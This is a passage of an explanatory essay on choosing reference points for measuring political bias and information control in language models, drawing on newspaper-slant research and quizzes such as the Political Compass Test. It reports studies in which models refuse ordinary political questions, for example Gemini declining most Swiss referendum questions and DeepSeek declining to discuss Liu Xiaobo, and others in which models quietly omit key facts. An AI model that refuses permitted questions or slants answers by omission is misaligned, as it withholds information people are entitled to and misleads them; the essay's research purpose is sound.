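# Choosing a Reference Point When Measuring Political Bias and Information Control in Language Models

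## What is a reference point, and why does every bias score need one?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on LLMs, and people ask them about taxes, elections, wars and politicians. Researchers, AI companies and governments therefore want to know whether the answers favour a political side, and whether some models withhold information that a state or a company would rather people did not have.

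Anyone who measures political bias in a language model has to compare its answers with a reference point, which could be the midpoint of a questionnaire, a parliament, the public, an encyclopedia or another model. Two studies can report opposite leanings from the same answers because they chose different reference points, even if neither made a mistake.

### How a model comes to give political answers

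Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models and found that about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated strongly with the models' stances, but a correlation over eight issues cannot show that the text caused them.

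Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text in whatever voice the opening suggests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then adjusts it towards the answers that raters prefer. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, before and after post-training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, while the post-trained version continued it with an explanation of the proposal.

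Post-training can also introduce a lean. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a series of invented incidents. In six of the seven, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 moved furthest, going from roughly indifferent towards China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1. This seems to conflict with the finding of Ceron and colleagues that the link between training text and political stance is already present in most base models. But that finding concerns welfare and migration policy, not disputes between states, and Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their multiple-choice test may miss leanings in a base model.

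The finished product adds two more layers, a system prompt and filters. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that system prompts can noticeably change how evenly a model treats opposing sides. Filters are separate programs that inspect the question or the draft answer and may replace the answer with an error or a stock message.

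An auditor examines the model from outside, asking it a fixed list of questions, often several times each. The auditor then turns the answers into numbers and compares them with a reference.

### Answer minus reference

The arithmetic is the same as in any laboratory. In the international vocabulary of metrology, JCGM's entry *measurement error* defines error as "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value" (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology). A bias score has the same form:

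bias score = measured answer − reference

A note to the entry adds that the size of an error is known when the reference value comes from a measurement standard or an agreed convention, but unknown when the reference is a true value that nobody has. A technician can check a set of scales against a certified weight, but there is no certified neutral answer on abortion, so a political bias score always rests on a convention. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

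Suppose a questionnaire has 100 policy questions, each with one option that its makers code as left. A model picks the left option on 60 of them. Legislators would pick it on 50, voters on 52 and university graduates on 63. The model therefore scores +10 relative to legislators, +8 relative to voters and −3 relative to graduates. The same 60 answers could truthfully be reported as left of legislators or right of graduates.

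The comparison group is the easiest of these choices to see. The others are the set of questions, the scale, the zero point (the point a study treats as unbiased), the wording of the prompt, and the person or program that does the scoring.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, shows how much a model's measured political position can depend on the questions it is asked. Barmettler gave 66 models Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council. The models were to the left of the parliament's average and generally agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or a no. Eight gave usable answers, and for most of these, agreement was highest around the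 political centre. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referendums, but eight models are too few to be conclusive.

Barmettler attributes the change to the gap between abstract principles and concrete decisions, which may be right. But the second test also replaced a four-point scale with a binary one, and the legislators' own answers with party recommendations, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

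xAI's Grok voted No on 45 of the same 48 referendums, and it did so about equally often when Yes was the progressive vote (91%) and when Yes was the conservative one (94%). The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book, offers the counterexample of a referee who always calls one kind of foul wrongly, but against both teams alike. The reviewer considers this referee incompetent, not biased. Whether Grok is biased depends on the reference point. It shows almost no lean when measured against balance between left and right, but a very large one when measured against indifference between change and the status quo. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* defines bias as deviation from a standard and distinguishes statistical, moral and legal standards, and a system can meet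 one of these while failing another.

Many studies adopt an existing zero point. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the literature for comparing models with the zero of a political test, or with the spread of human opinion, without arguing that either is neutral.

Wording matters because it can rule out the answer a model would otherwise give. If the only options are "agree" and "disagree", the model cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides. Tam suggests that forced choices may partly explain the left lean found in many earlier studies, since Llama gave balanced answers to open-ended prompts. This is plausible, but Tam tested only one model and did not give it the forced-choice questionnaires for comparison.

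The answers also have to be scored, and when there are thousands of free-text answers, the scorer is usually another language model, called an LLM grader. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three graders on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left) and tested them on three control texts. The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one +15.5, though it should have scored about zero. Claude averaged +24.8 in the main test, which is a lean of about 25 points from the scale's zero but only about 9 from the balanced text's score. One control text is weak grounds for correcting the scores, but it does show that a grader can shift the zero point. The three graders agreed closely with one another, but this doesn't validate the scale's zero, because they also agreed on the +15.5.

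Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity do not score zero under the strict scoring rules in its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Graders can also misapply their instructions. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested three graders on 2,460 pairs of opposing requests and found that one, from Cohere, applied the rule for refusals backwards.

### Level claims and difference claims

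A level claim, such as "this model leans left", is a statement that a model is biased in itself. It needs a zero point that somebody has defended. Difference claims, such as "this model answers further to the left than that one" or "this model refuses more often in Russian than in English", need a fair comparison but no zero point.

The invented example shows why. Let a second model pick the left option on 70 questions. It stands ten points to the left of the first model whether the reference is legislators, voters or graduates, because the reference, r, drops out:

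(70 − r) − (60 − r) = 10

This works only while r stays the same. If we score the first model against its own country's voters, at 52, and the second against the voters of a more left-wing country, at 60, the results are +8 and +10, and most of the gap between the models disappears. The same applies to graders. A grader that adds 15 points to every model doesn't affect a difference claim, but one that favors a particular model's prose or a particular language invalidates it.

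Some evidence suggests that comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores. Barmettler cites measurements in which the identity of the model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing of the question explained under 2%. But it is still hard to test models under equal conditions. In its own comparison, Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt and without extended reasoning, GPT-5 with a little reasoning and no system prompt, and Grok 4 with reasoning and its system prompt. Anthropic says it could not hold everything constant, so comparing two of those scores means comparing the setups as well as the models.

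### Slant and information control

Slant is a systematic lean in what an answer says, stresses or leaves out. An answer can be slanted without saying anything false; OpenAI counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias "even when individual facts are correct". Information control means that a state, or a company acting for itself or under state pressure, restricts or steers what people can learn. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Google's Gemini declined 98% of Barmettler's referendum questions in the main German-language test, which withheld a lot of information without favouring any side. A model may also lean left on taxation without anyone having intended to restrict information.

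The most obvious form of information control is refusal, a response that declines the request. Canned replies and error messages count as refusals. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures. In one of their examples, DeepSeek apologized and said it could not answer a question about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident and Nobel peace laureate.

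Soft censorship, in which the model answers but omits or plays down key facts, is harder to spot. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a Chinese model's reply to a question about internet censorship in China. The reply omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, but included a statement that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. That statement is state-favoured content, because it gives the official account in place of the missing facts.

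How a study defines censorship determines which kinds it can find. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats censorship as a kind of refusal and leaves out soft censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply on only 12. On some of the others, DeepSeek's answers omitted material that had appeared in its own reasoning or used wording in line with the state's. Counting only blocked answers would have made DeepSeek look almost unrestricted.

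Measuring omission also requires a reference point, because a fact is missing only relative to some view of what the answer should have included. Noels and colleagues used the other models as that reference point. They counted an omission when at least 80% of the other models mentioned something, such as an accusation of war crimes against a politician, and one model did not. They acknowledge that their panel was mostly Western and may therefore overstate what non-Western models leave out. Refusals can be counted directly, but calling a refusal rate high still requires a comparison, such as with the same model's refusal rate on ordinary questions.

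### Who caused the restriction?

Pan and Xu define censorship by its cause, as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". When asked 145 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese, the four Chinese models they tested refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five foreign models refused less than 3% of the time. The difference is large, but it does not show that government orders caused it, and Pan and Xu say their study establishes no causal link.

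Training text can also lead to similar answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an American model, on media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers. A developer who merely collects Chinese web pages could get some of this effect without noticing and without an order from anyone, though the state would still have influenced the model through its newspapers.

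Legal caution can also cause refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) borrows the term "collateral censorship" for companies' suppression of lawful speech to avoid liability, as when a model will not repeat a public list of people accused of sexual harassment. Some refusals occur simply because the model has no information about the politician in question.

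Noels and colleagues take error messages and canned texts as signs of a filter, and refusals in varied, natural wording as signs of training. This locates the layer where the restriction sits but does not identify who wanted it there. They use the word "censorship" without requiring intent because, they note, an outside auditor often cannot assess it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, also leaves intent open. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that ten commercial models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments, "whether through intentional design choices or not".

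A claim about what caused a model's answers needs evidence beyond the answers themselves, and Pan and Xu supply some. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign names companies that had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. These records make a government cause much more likely for Chinese models as a group, but they cannot show that a particular rule caused a particular refusal.

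The candidates for a reference point, for slant and for information control, are:

- a political centre, taken from a questionnaire, a legislature or the parties
- the opinions of the general public
- equal treatment of opposing requests
- the approval of users on both sides of an issue
- the factual evidence
- a legal or governmental standard
- a country's score for freedom or press freedom
- another model, or the same model in another language or on less sensitive topics

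## What did the dispute over newspaper slant show about choosing a centre?

Social scientists were measuring newspapers against a political centre well before chatbots existed. The best-known attempt is by Tim Groseclose, a political scientist, and Jeffrey Milyo, an economist, who reported in 2005 that 18 of 20 major American news outlets stood to the left of the average voter. Earlier measures of slant could rank newspapers, but none could show whether the New York Times was more liberal than Senator Edward Kennedy. *A Measure of Media Bias* put news outlets and politicians on the same scale, so Groseclose and Milyo could locate the middle and measure each outlet's distance from it. Critics disputed every part of this level claim.

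### From citations to a score

The scale comes from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group that rates members of Congress by how often they vote the way it wants. A score of 0 is the most conservative and 100 the most liberal. Groseclose and Milyo used a version adjusted to allow comparison across years and between the House and the Senate. On this version, the average Republican in the 1990s scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3.

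Newspapers do not vote in Congress, so the two researchers compared them with legislators by looking at which policy groups each cited. They took a list of 200 groups from a website, including think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and campaigning organisations such as the National Rifle Association. Research assistants, about half of them supporters of Al Gore and half of George W. Bush, searched the Congressional Record for 1993 to 2002 and the news coverage of the 20 outlets. They skipped editorials. They also skipped citations that only criticised a group or that gave it a label such as "conservative", because the researchers wanted to count only citations that treated a group as a disinterested expert.

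If the New York Times cites one group twice as often as another, Groseclose and Milyo estimate the ideological score of a member of Congress who did the same in speeches, and they give the newspaper that score. They don't have to decide whether a group is liberal, because they infer its leaning from the legislators who cite it.

With 200 groups the matching needs a formula. The probability that legislator *i*, when citing some group, picks group *j* is

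P(*i* cites *j*) = exp(aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the legislator's adjusted ADA score. aⱼ represents the nonpolitical reasons to cite group *j*, such as a reputation for careful research, and bⱼ measures how much more attractive the group becomes as the legislator becomes more liberal. The denominator sums over all the groups so that the probabilities add up to one. The estimate of b was 0.038 for Brookings and 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank further to the right. Over the 68 points from the average Republican to the average Democrat, that difference of 0.012 multiplies the odds of choosing Brookings over the American Enterprise Institute by about 2.3.

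For a news outlet *m*, the same formula applies with an unknown score cₘ in place of xᵢ. A computer searches for the values of a, b and c that make all the observed citations most likely. The method depends on the a's and b's being the same for legislators and reporters, because if reporters had their own a's, we could no longer use the citations in Congress to work out where an outlet stands.

The average outlet scored 62.6. The New York Times and CBS Evening News each scored 73.7, close to Senator Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, at 74.2. Fox News' Special Report scored 39.7 and the Washington Times 35.4. The oddest result was the Wall Street Journal, whose news pages scored 85.1, further left than the average Democrat in Congress. Groseclose and Milyo defended this result by noting that they had excluded the paper's conservative editorial page, and that in a poll more Democrats than Republicans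 said they trusted the paper.

Groseclose and Milyo say that "bias" in their sense has nothing to do with accuracy. One of their examples is a New York Times report that the tax authorities were auditing the working poor more often and people earning over $100,000 less often. They accept that everything in it was true, but count it as the kind of story a liberal is more likely to tell. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *More on Gloseclose and Milyo* (2005) objects that the story reported a real change at a large federal agency, and that it is hard to see how a newspaper could avoid this kind of bias except by waiting to see what its rivals print.

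### Where is the middle of Congress?

Groseclose and Milyo needed a zero point to turn a score of 62.6 into a measure of bias, and they admitted that choosing one was somewhat more arbitrary than measuring the score. They chose the position of the average American voter, which they estimated by averaging House and Senate scores for 1995 to 1999. They weighted each senator by the state's population and added imaginary, very liberal legislators for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members. This gave an estimate of 50.1.

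These are sensible corrections, and the last one works against the paper's conclusion, since a more liberal centre makes the media look less liberal. But other sensible choices were available. The draft circulated in 2004 used the median member of the House. The published article used averages instead, because medians are unstable when most legislators sit near the two ends of the scale. In 1999 only three of the hundred senators scored between 33 and 67, so the average falls in a part of the scale with hardly any senators.

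After the same corrections, the median was 40.6 for the House and 58.2 for the Senate, according to a footnote in the article. Subtracting each median from the published scores shows how much the choice of centre matters.

| Outlet | Score | Distance from the average (50.1) | Distance from the House median (40.6) | Distance from the Senate median (58.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Times | 35.4 | −14.7 | −5.2 | −22.8 |
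| Fox News' Special Report | 39.7 | −10.4 | −0.9 | −18.5 |
| NewsHour with Jim Lehrer | 55.8 | +5.7 | +15.2 | −2.4 |
| ABC World News Tonight | 61.0 | +10.9 | +20.4 | +2.8 |
| NPR Morning Edition | 66.3 | +16.2 | +25.7 | +8.1 |
| New York Times | 73.7 | +23.6 | +33.1 | +15.5 |
| Wall Street Journal (news) | 85.1 | +35.0 | +44.5 | +26.9 |

Positive numbers mean left of the chosen centre. Fox's programme is almost exactly neutral when measured against the House median. Five of the 20 outlets lean right when measured against the Senate median, including the NewsHour, which Groseclose and Milyo ranked as the most centrist. Their main conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because 15 outlets are to the left of all three centres, but those centres are based on American legislators. Groseclose and Milyo note that many people would call Lieberman centrist or even right-leaning by world standards,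 and that nearly all the outlets would then be right of centre. They chose an American centre because the outlets sell to Americans and the public argument was about American opinion.

Groseclose and Milyo offered one check on their centre that did not rely on Congress. Three of the four moderators of the 2004 presidential and vice-presidential debates worked for the three outlets they had ranked nearest the centre, and both campaigns had agreed to the moderators. The idea is good, but the evidence is weak because a campaign can accept a moderator for many reasons and the check rests on only three people.

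The more basic objection is that there may be no reason to call the centre unbiased. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued briefly in *Measuring media* (2007) that "bias" implies a departure from the truth or from some unbiased position, and he did not see the two authors measuring either. Their own footnotes support his point. They imagine a case in which most of the facts about free trade favour it, but liberals and moderates in Congress believe it is harmful and mostly cite facts against it. On their definition, an unbiased journalist would then have to report more facts against free trade than for it. They consider the dispute over the word semantic, and even suggest that journalists should perhaps aim first to report a fair sample of the facts. They reject this as a measure because no researcher could list all the facts relevant to a story, which is a good practical reason for using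 Congress but doesn't make Congress neutral.

Groseclose's later book, *Left Turn*, made it even harder to choose a neutral point. According to Gelman's *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias* (2011), Groseclose concluded that the average voter stands at about 50 only because the media have pulled voters left, and would otherwise stand at about 25. If that is right, the average voter cannot serve as an unbiased reference, because the media being measured have already shifted voters' views. With neutral set at 25, the Wall Street Journal would be 60 points from neutral instead of 35, even with no change in its coverage.

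### Do reporters and legislators cite for the same reasons?

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, criticised the scale rather than the choice of zero point. He raised the problem with Groseclose in 2003 and set it out in a blog post, *The problems with the Groseclose/Milyo study of media bias*. A reporter may call the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal group, because its analysts understand the tax system, while a member of Congress generally wants a source who agrees. If more of the recognised experts work at liberal or centrist groups, the press will cite those groups more than Congress does, even if reporters ignore politics when choosing experts.

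Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gave further reasons why citations in Congress and in the press could differ. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, puts much of its effort into supplying legislators with material. If it does this well, Congress cites it more than the press does, and the formula counts the difference as liberal bias in the media. The formula can also misclassify a balanced article. In the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, reporters constantly quoted Bush administration officials. If an article quoted both an official and Amnesty International to give opposing views, it counted as a citation on the left because only Amnesty was on the list.

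In reply to the point about expertise, Groseclose and Milyo agreed that a difference between reporters and legislators could distort the scores, but said it could do so in either direction. Reporters might care more or less than legislators about a group's quality, and the better groups might be liberal or conservative. Two of these four combinations make the media look too liberal, and the other two make them look too conservative. The logic is sound, but the four combinations need not be equally likely, and the critics had given reasons for thinking one was the most likely.

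Their second answer was a test. They added three markers of scholarly quality to the formula: whether a group invites the public to join, whether its staff have titles such as "fellow", and whether its office is not on K Street, the Washington street known for lobbyists. This moved the outlets' average score by less than three points. The average was 12.5 points from the centre, so quality as they measured it could not explain the result. Nyhan replied that they had measured it badly. Conservative groups had copied the outward form of the older think tanks, including the title of "fellow", and the markers put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, in the same class as the RAND Corporation. He seems right that the test cannot settle the matter, though he did not measure the distortion either.

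The published counts suggest that something besides ideology separates the two professions. The legislators who cited Brookings and those who cited the World Wildlife Fund had similar average scores, 53.3 and 50.4. Congress cited Brookings 320 times and the Fund 130 times, about 2.5 to 1. The news outlets cited them 1,392 and 101 times, nearly 14 to 1. A lean to the left can hardly explain this difference, because neither group is much to the left of the other. Reporters probably just have more use for Brookings. Such differences may or may not cancel out over 200 groups, and the formula can't be used to check, since it is built on the assumption that they don't exist.

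### The list of groups and the shape of the formula

The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg attacked the 2004 draft on the blog Language Log, largely over its list of groups. In a reply published by Language Log (2004), Groseclose and Milyo quote him as calling the list a "jumble" with no stated criteria. Nunberg named two conservative-leaning groups that the list left out, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Conference of Catholic Bishops, and argued that such omissions exaggerated the media's liberal tilt.

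Groseclose and Milyo replied that an unbalanced list need not unbalance the result, because legislators and reporters face the same list. They compare it to studying how arm length depends on height, where a sample with too many tall people still gives the right relationship. This point also matters for anyone building a questionnaire. They then tried Nunberg's suggestion, using a simpler version of their method. Adding the manufacturers raised the number of conservative citations by 4.1% at ABC World News Tonight but by 8.8% in Congress, so ABC moved 1.16 points to the left relative to Congress. The New York Times moved 1.52 points to the right. With both groups added, eight outlets shifted left by an average of 0.46 points.

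So Nunberg's examples did not help his case, and the charge that the list was too conservative or too liberal mostly fails. But the arm-length comparison works only if height and arm length are related in the same way in both populations. Lawyers, Guns & Money was willing to grant that the list's political balance did not matter, but still objected to mixing think tanks with campaigning groups. Reporters cite think tanks as authorities, but they often mention campaigning groups because the groups are themselves the news. If so, the number of each on the list does matter, and the objection becomes a version of Nyhan's.

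The authors also conceded a point to Nunberg about how to count. Their draft had given roughly equal weight to counting citations and counting quoted sentences. When they counted sentences, the Washington Times scored 48.0 and ABC's Good Morning America 45.4, which made the Washington Times the more liberal. They moved this version to an appendix, partly because a few long quotations dominated it and partly because it disagreed with common wisdom. The first reason is statistical, but the second means that the outlets' reputations, which the study was supposed to test, influenced the choice of measure.

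Another linguist, Mark Liberman, criticised the formula itself in Language Log's *Linguistics, politics, mathematics* (2005). He imagined a legislator called Walter Wingnut with an ADA score of 0. The formula multiplies a group's b by the legislator's score, so the product is zero for Walter, and he should be as likely to cite a left-wing group as a right-wing one with the same a. Mildred Moonbat, who scores 100, should care a great deal about ideology. Liberman called this preposterous. Several readers told him that the problem would disappear on a scale centred at zero, but he pointed out that the published scale runs from 0 to 100. He admitted that he did not know how this affected the outlets' scores.

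It has none. We can shift the zero of the scale by any amount *s* and write

aⱼ + bⱼx = (aⱼ + bⱼs) + bⱼ(x − s)

The part in the first bracket is just another constant for group *j*. Those constants are estimated freely, so the model gives the same probabilities, and matches every outlet with the same legislators, wherever the scale begins. If conservatives avoid a left-wing group, the group gets a low *a*. Liberman was right on a narrower point, that *a* mixes a group's reputation with its appeal to conservatives and so is not a clean measure of quality. That affects how we interpret the values of *a* but doesn't change the outlets' positions.

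### Comparing newspapers with each other

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the language of more than 400 American daily newspapers with the language of Congress. They counted two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record and picked the 1,000 that best separated the parties, using a chi-squared statistic, which measures how unevenly two groups use a phrase. For example, Republicans said "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax".

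For each phrase *p* they then drew a straight line through the legislators, relating how much a legislator used the phrase to the share of the vote that George W. Bush had won in the legislator's constituency in 2004. The line has a starting height aₚ and a slope bₚ (different quantities from the a's and b's above). If fₚ is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases in a newspaper, the newspaper's slant is

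slant = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

With a single phrase, this reduces to (f − a)/b. Suppose "death tax" makes up 1% of the listed phrases used by a legislator whose constituents gave Bush no votes, and that share rises by 0.04 percentage points for every point of Bush's vote. A newspaper in which it makes up 3% then scores (3 − 1)/0.04 = 50, the same as a legislator from an evenly split constituency. With 1,000 phrases, those whose use changes most steeply with Bush's vote have the most weight in the score.

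Gentzkow and Shapiro do not call 50 neutral or everything above it biased. As Nyhan quotes them, they disclaim any comparison with a benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting. They wanted to explain why newspapers differ, so they only needed to compare newspapers with each other. They found that the politics of a newspaper's readers accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in slant, and the identity of its owner for far less. They did make one claim about the level of slant, that newspapers showed no economically significant bias relative to the slant that would earn the most profit. They named that reference point explicitly, so readers can disagree with it.

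The narrower claim is easier to defend because it compares newspapers with each other, so errors that they all share largely cancel out. One such error arises because reporters do not talk like politicians. A phrase such as "estate tax" may be ordinary English to an editor and a party signal to a senator. Errors that differ between newspapers remain. For example, "natural gas" was on the Republican side of the list, but a paper in a gas-producing region will print it often whatever its politics.

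Groseclose used the newer index to support the older one, arguing that the two agreed. Nyhan checked and found that only six newspapers appeared in both studies, and that the correlation between the two indexes was 0.36. Leaving out the Wall Street Journal, for which the newer data may have included opinion articles by mistake, raised the correlation to 0.94. Leaving out the Washington Times instead changed it to −0.90. With only six newspapers, one of them far from the rest, the correlation is very weak evidence for or against agreement. Nyhan still recommended the newer index's phrase method as the better starting point, and researchers have since scored AI-written text against congressional language in a similar way.

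### Partisanship from pure chance

Counting phrases can show a difference between two parties that speak identically, a problem Gentzkow and Shapiro described with Matt Taddy in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019). They defined the partisanship of speech as how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. If the parties speak identically, the observer is right half the time, so the correct value is 50%, but the obvious way to estimate it from a transcript gives a higher number.

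Imagine that they do, and that each phrase occurs exactly twice in the record, each time from the mouth of a Republican or a Democrat with equal chance. Half of the phrases will then, by luck, have come from one party only. An analyst who takes the record at face value treats those phrases as certain giveaways and the others as uninformative, and reports that a single phrase identifies the speaker's party with an average probability of 75%. If each phrase occurs *n* times, the reported figure is

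50% + 50%/*n*

That is 55% with ten uses per phrase and 50.5% with a hundred. The error always overstates partisanship, and a larger vocabulary does not reduce it unless each phrase is also used more often. Congress uses hundreds of thousands of different phrases, most of them rarely.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy exposed the problem by randomly shuffling the party labels, which removes any real difference between the parties, and repeating the standard calculation. They still found substantial partisanship. One of their remedies is to judge each speaker's phrases by what everyone else said, so that a phrase only one person used provides no evidence of that person's party. After correction, the measured partisanship of congressional speech was low and fairly steady for more than a century before rising sharply in the early 1990s.

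The same thing can happen with chatbots. If we randomly split a few dozen answers from one model into two piles and look for the phrases that best distinguish the piles, we will find some. Before reporting that two models "use different political language", an auditor should shuffle the models' names across the answers and see how much difference remains.

### What an auditor can use

A centre based on politicians' positions shifts when those positions change. Groseclose and Milyo also calculated a centre for 1975 to 1994, before the Republicans took Congress, and got 54.0 instead of 50.1. An outlet that stayed at 52 would have gone from leaning right to leaning left. Nyhan points out that under this definition the press would have to adjust its citations after a major congressional election to stay unbiased. A language model that its developer has stopped updating cannot make that adjustment.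 An audit that uses such a centre should report the centre's date and show the result against a couple of other centres, as Groseclose and Milyo did.

The result depends a good deal on the items used, and sometimes one item or one person affects it more than anybody would guess. The legislators who cited the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a group most Americans would place on the left, had an average score of 49.8, slightly right of centre. This was because Senator Mitch McConnell, a Republican who was fighting a campaign finance bill that the ACLU also opposed, supplied about an eighth of the group's citations in Congress. Without McConnell, the average rises to 55.9. Dropping the ACLU altogether only moved the outlets' average from 62.6 to 62.8, but nobody could have known that without trying it. The equivalent test for a language model is to remove each question or topic in turn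 and see whether the score stays about the same.

Different claims about a newspaper's slant depend on different assumptions. To say that the New York Times is biased by 23.6 points, we must assume that reporters and legislators cite groups for the same reasons and that the average of Congress is neutral. To say that it sounds like Joe Lieberman, we need only the first assumption. To say that it is 7.4 points to the left of NPR's Morning Edition, we need neither in full, only that the list sorts groups roughly from left to right and that reporters at the two outlets have similar habits. But even this claim requires a fair comparison, which the study did not make, because it scored the Times on ten months of coverage, most of it after September 11, and Morning Edition on more than eleven years.

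## Can the political centre or the general public serve as zero for a language model?

Most reports that chatbots lean left come from audits that place a model on a political scale and measure its distance from the middle. Auditors may take that middle from the makers of a quiz, opinion surveys or speeches in Congress. They also face a difficulty that Groseclose and Milyo did not, because a model may answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking, while a newspaper prints the same article for every reader.

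### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz from 2001 with 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed." The respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the website returns two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left to right, and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian. In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, and many studies have since used the quiz on other models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that its unmodified baseline model falls in the same quarter under the website's own scoring.

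The quiz's makers, The Political Compass, describe it as suitable for "all democracies" but keep the scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered the formula by submitting 372 complete sets of random answers and finding the weights that reproduced the scores. They found that 18 statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score, and one towards neither. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

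On this formula, a respondent who answers at random scores zero on average, but Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that zero is the position of any public. A model can therefore score near the centre by answering incoherently. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, and the smallest scored near the centre because it chose the left and right sides equally often. The largest Gemma model chose the left or libertarian side on about 70% of the statements. Telling it to be a centrist mostly made its answers milder. The share of economic statements to which it gave "strong" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share on which it took the left side fell only from 71% to 64%.

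Some of the statements are so extreme that rejecting them is weak evidence of a model's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded all 62 by hand, 36 as right, 20 as left and 6 as neither. One of the right-coded statements is "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races." Another is that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to have children. Most conservative politicians would reject both, yet rejecting them moves a model towards the left-libertarian quarter.

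IDRlabs, which publishes a quiz called the Political Coordinates Test, claims that a rival quiz, apparently the Compass, has a left-libertarian baseline and labels almost every present-day party right-wing authoritarian. IDRlabs has a commercial interest in this claim, but if the claim is correct and does refer to the Compass, a model at the Compass's zero would be to the left of nearly all parties. IDRlabs says it set its own zero at the actual centre of Western democracies, so the two quizzes could place the same model on opposite sides of zero.

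*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Compass as a consistent and manageable way to compare many models, and notes that other quizzes have shown a lean in the same direction. This is a reasonable defence of using it to measure differences, as long as the auditor also varies the prompt. Earlier work summarised in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that models' answers can flip when a prompt forces them to choose an option. The Compass's four options also don't allow a model to decline to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) let models answer freely and added a category for avoiding the question. They found that unmodified models often avoided taking a side, though they tested only two, both small or old by current standards.

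### Does a better questionnaire give a better zero?

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that the Compass comes with little documentation of how its makers developed and tested it. The researchers compared it with political questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and took 89 statements from the two sources. They had GPT-4 write a reworded version and a politically opposite version of each statement, and they introduced each version in ten ways, from a request for an opinion to no introduction. They put the resulting 30 prompts per statement to 11 models three times, which produced 88,110 responses. The models, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

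A classifier sorted the mostly free-text answers into agreement, disagreement and neutrality. For the left-wing statements, let L be the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, and let R be the same for the right-wing statements. Then

bias = (R − L) / 2

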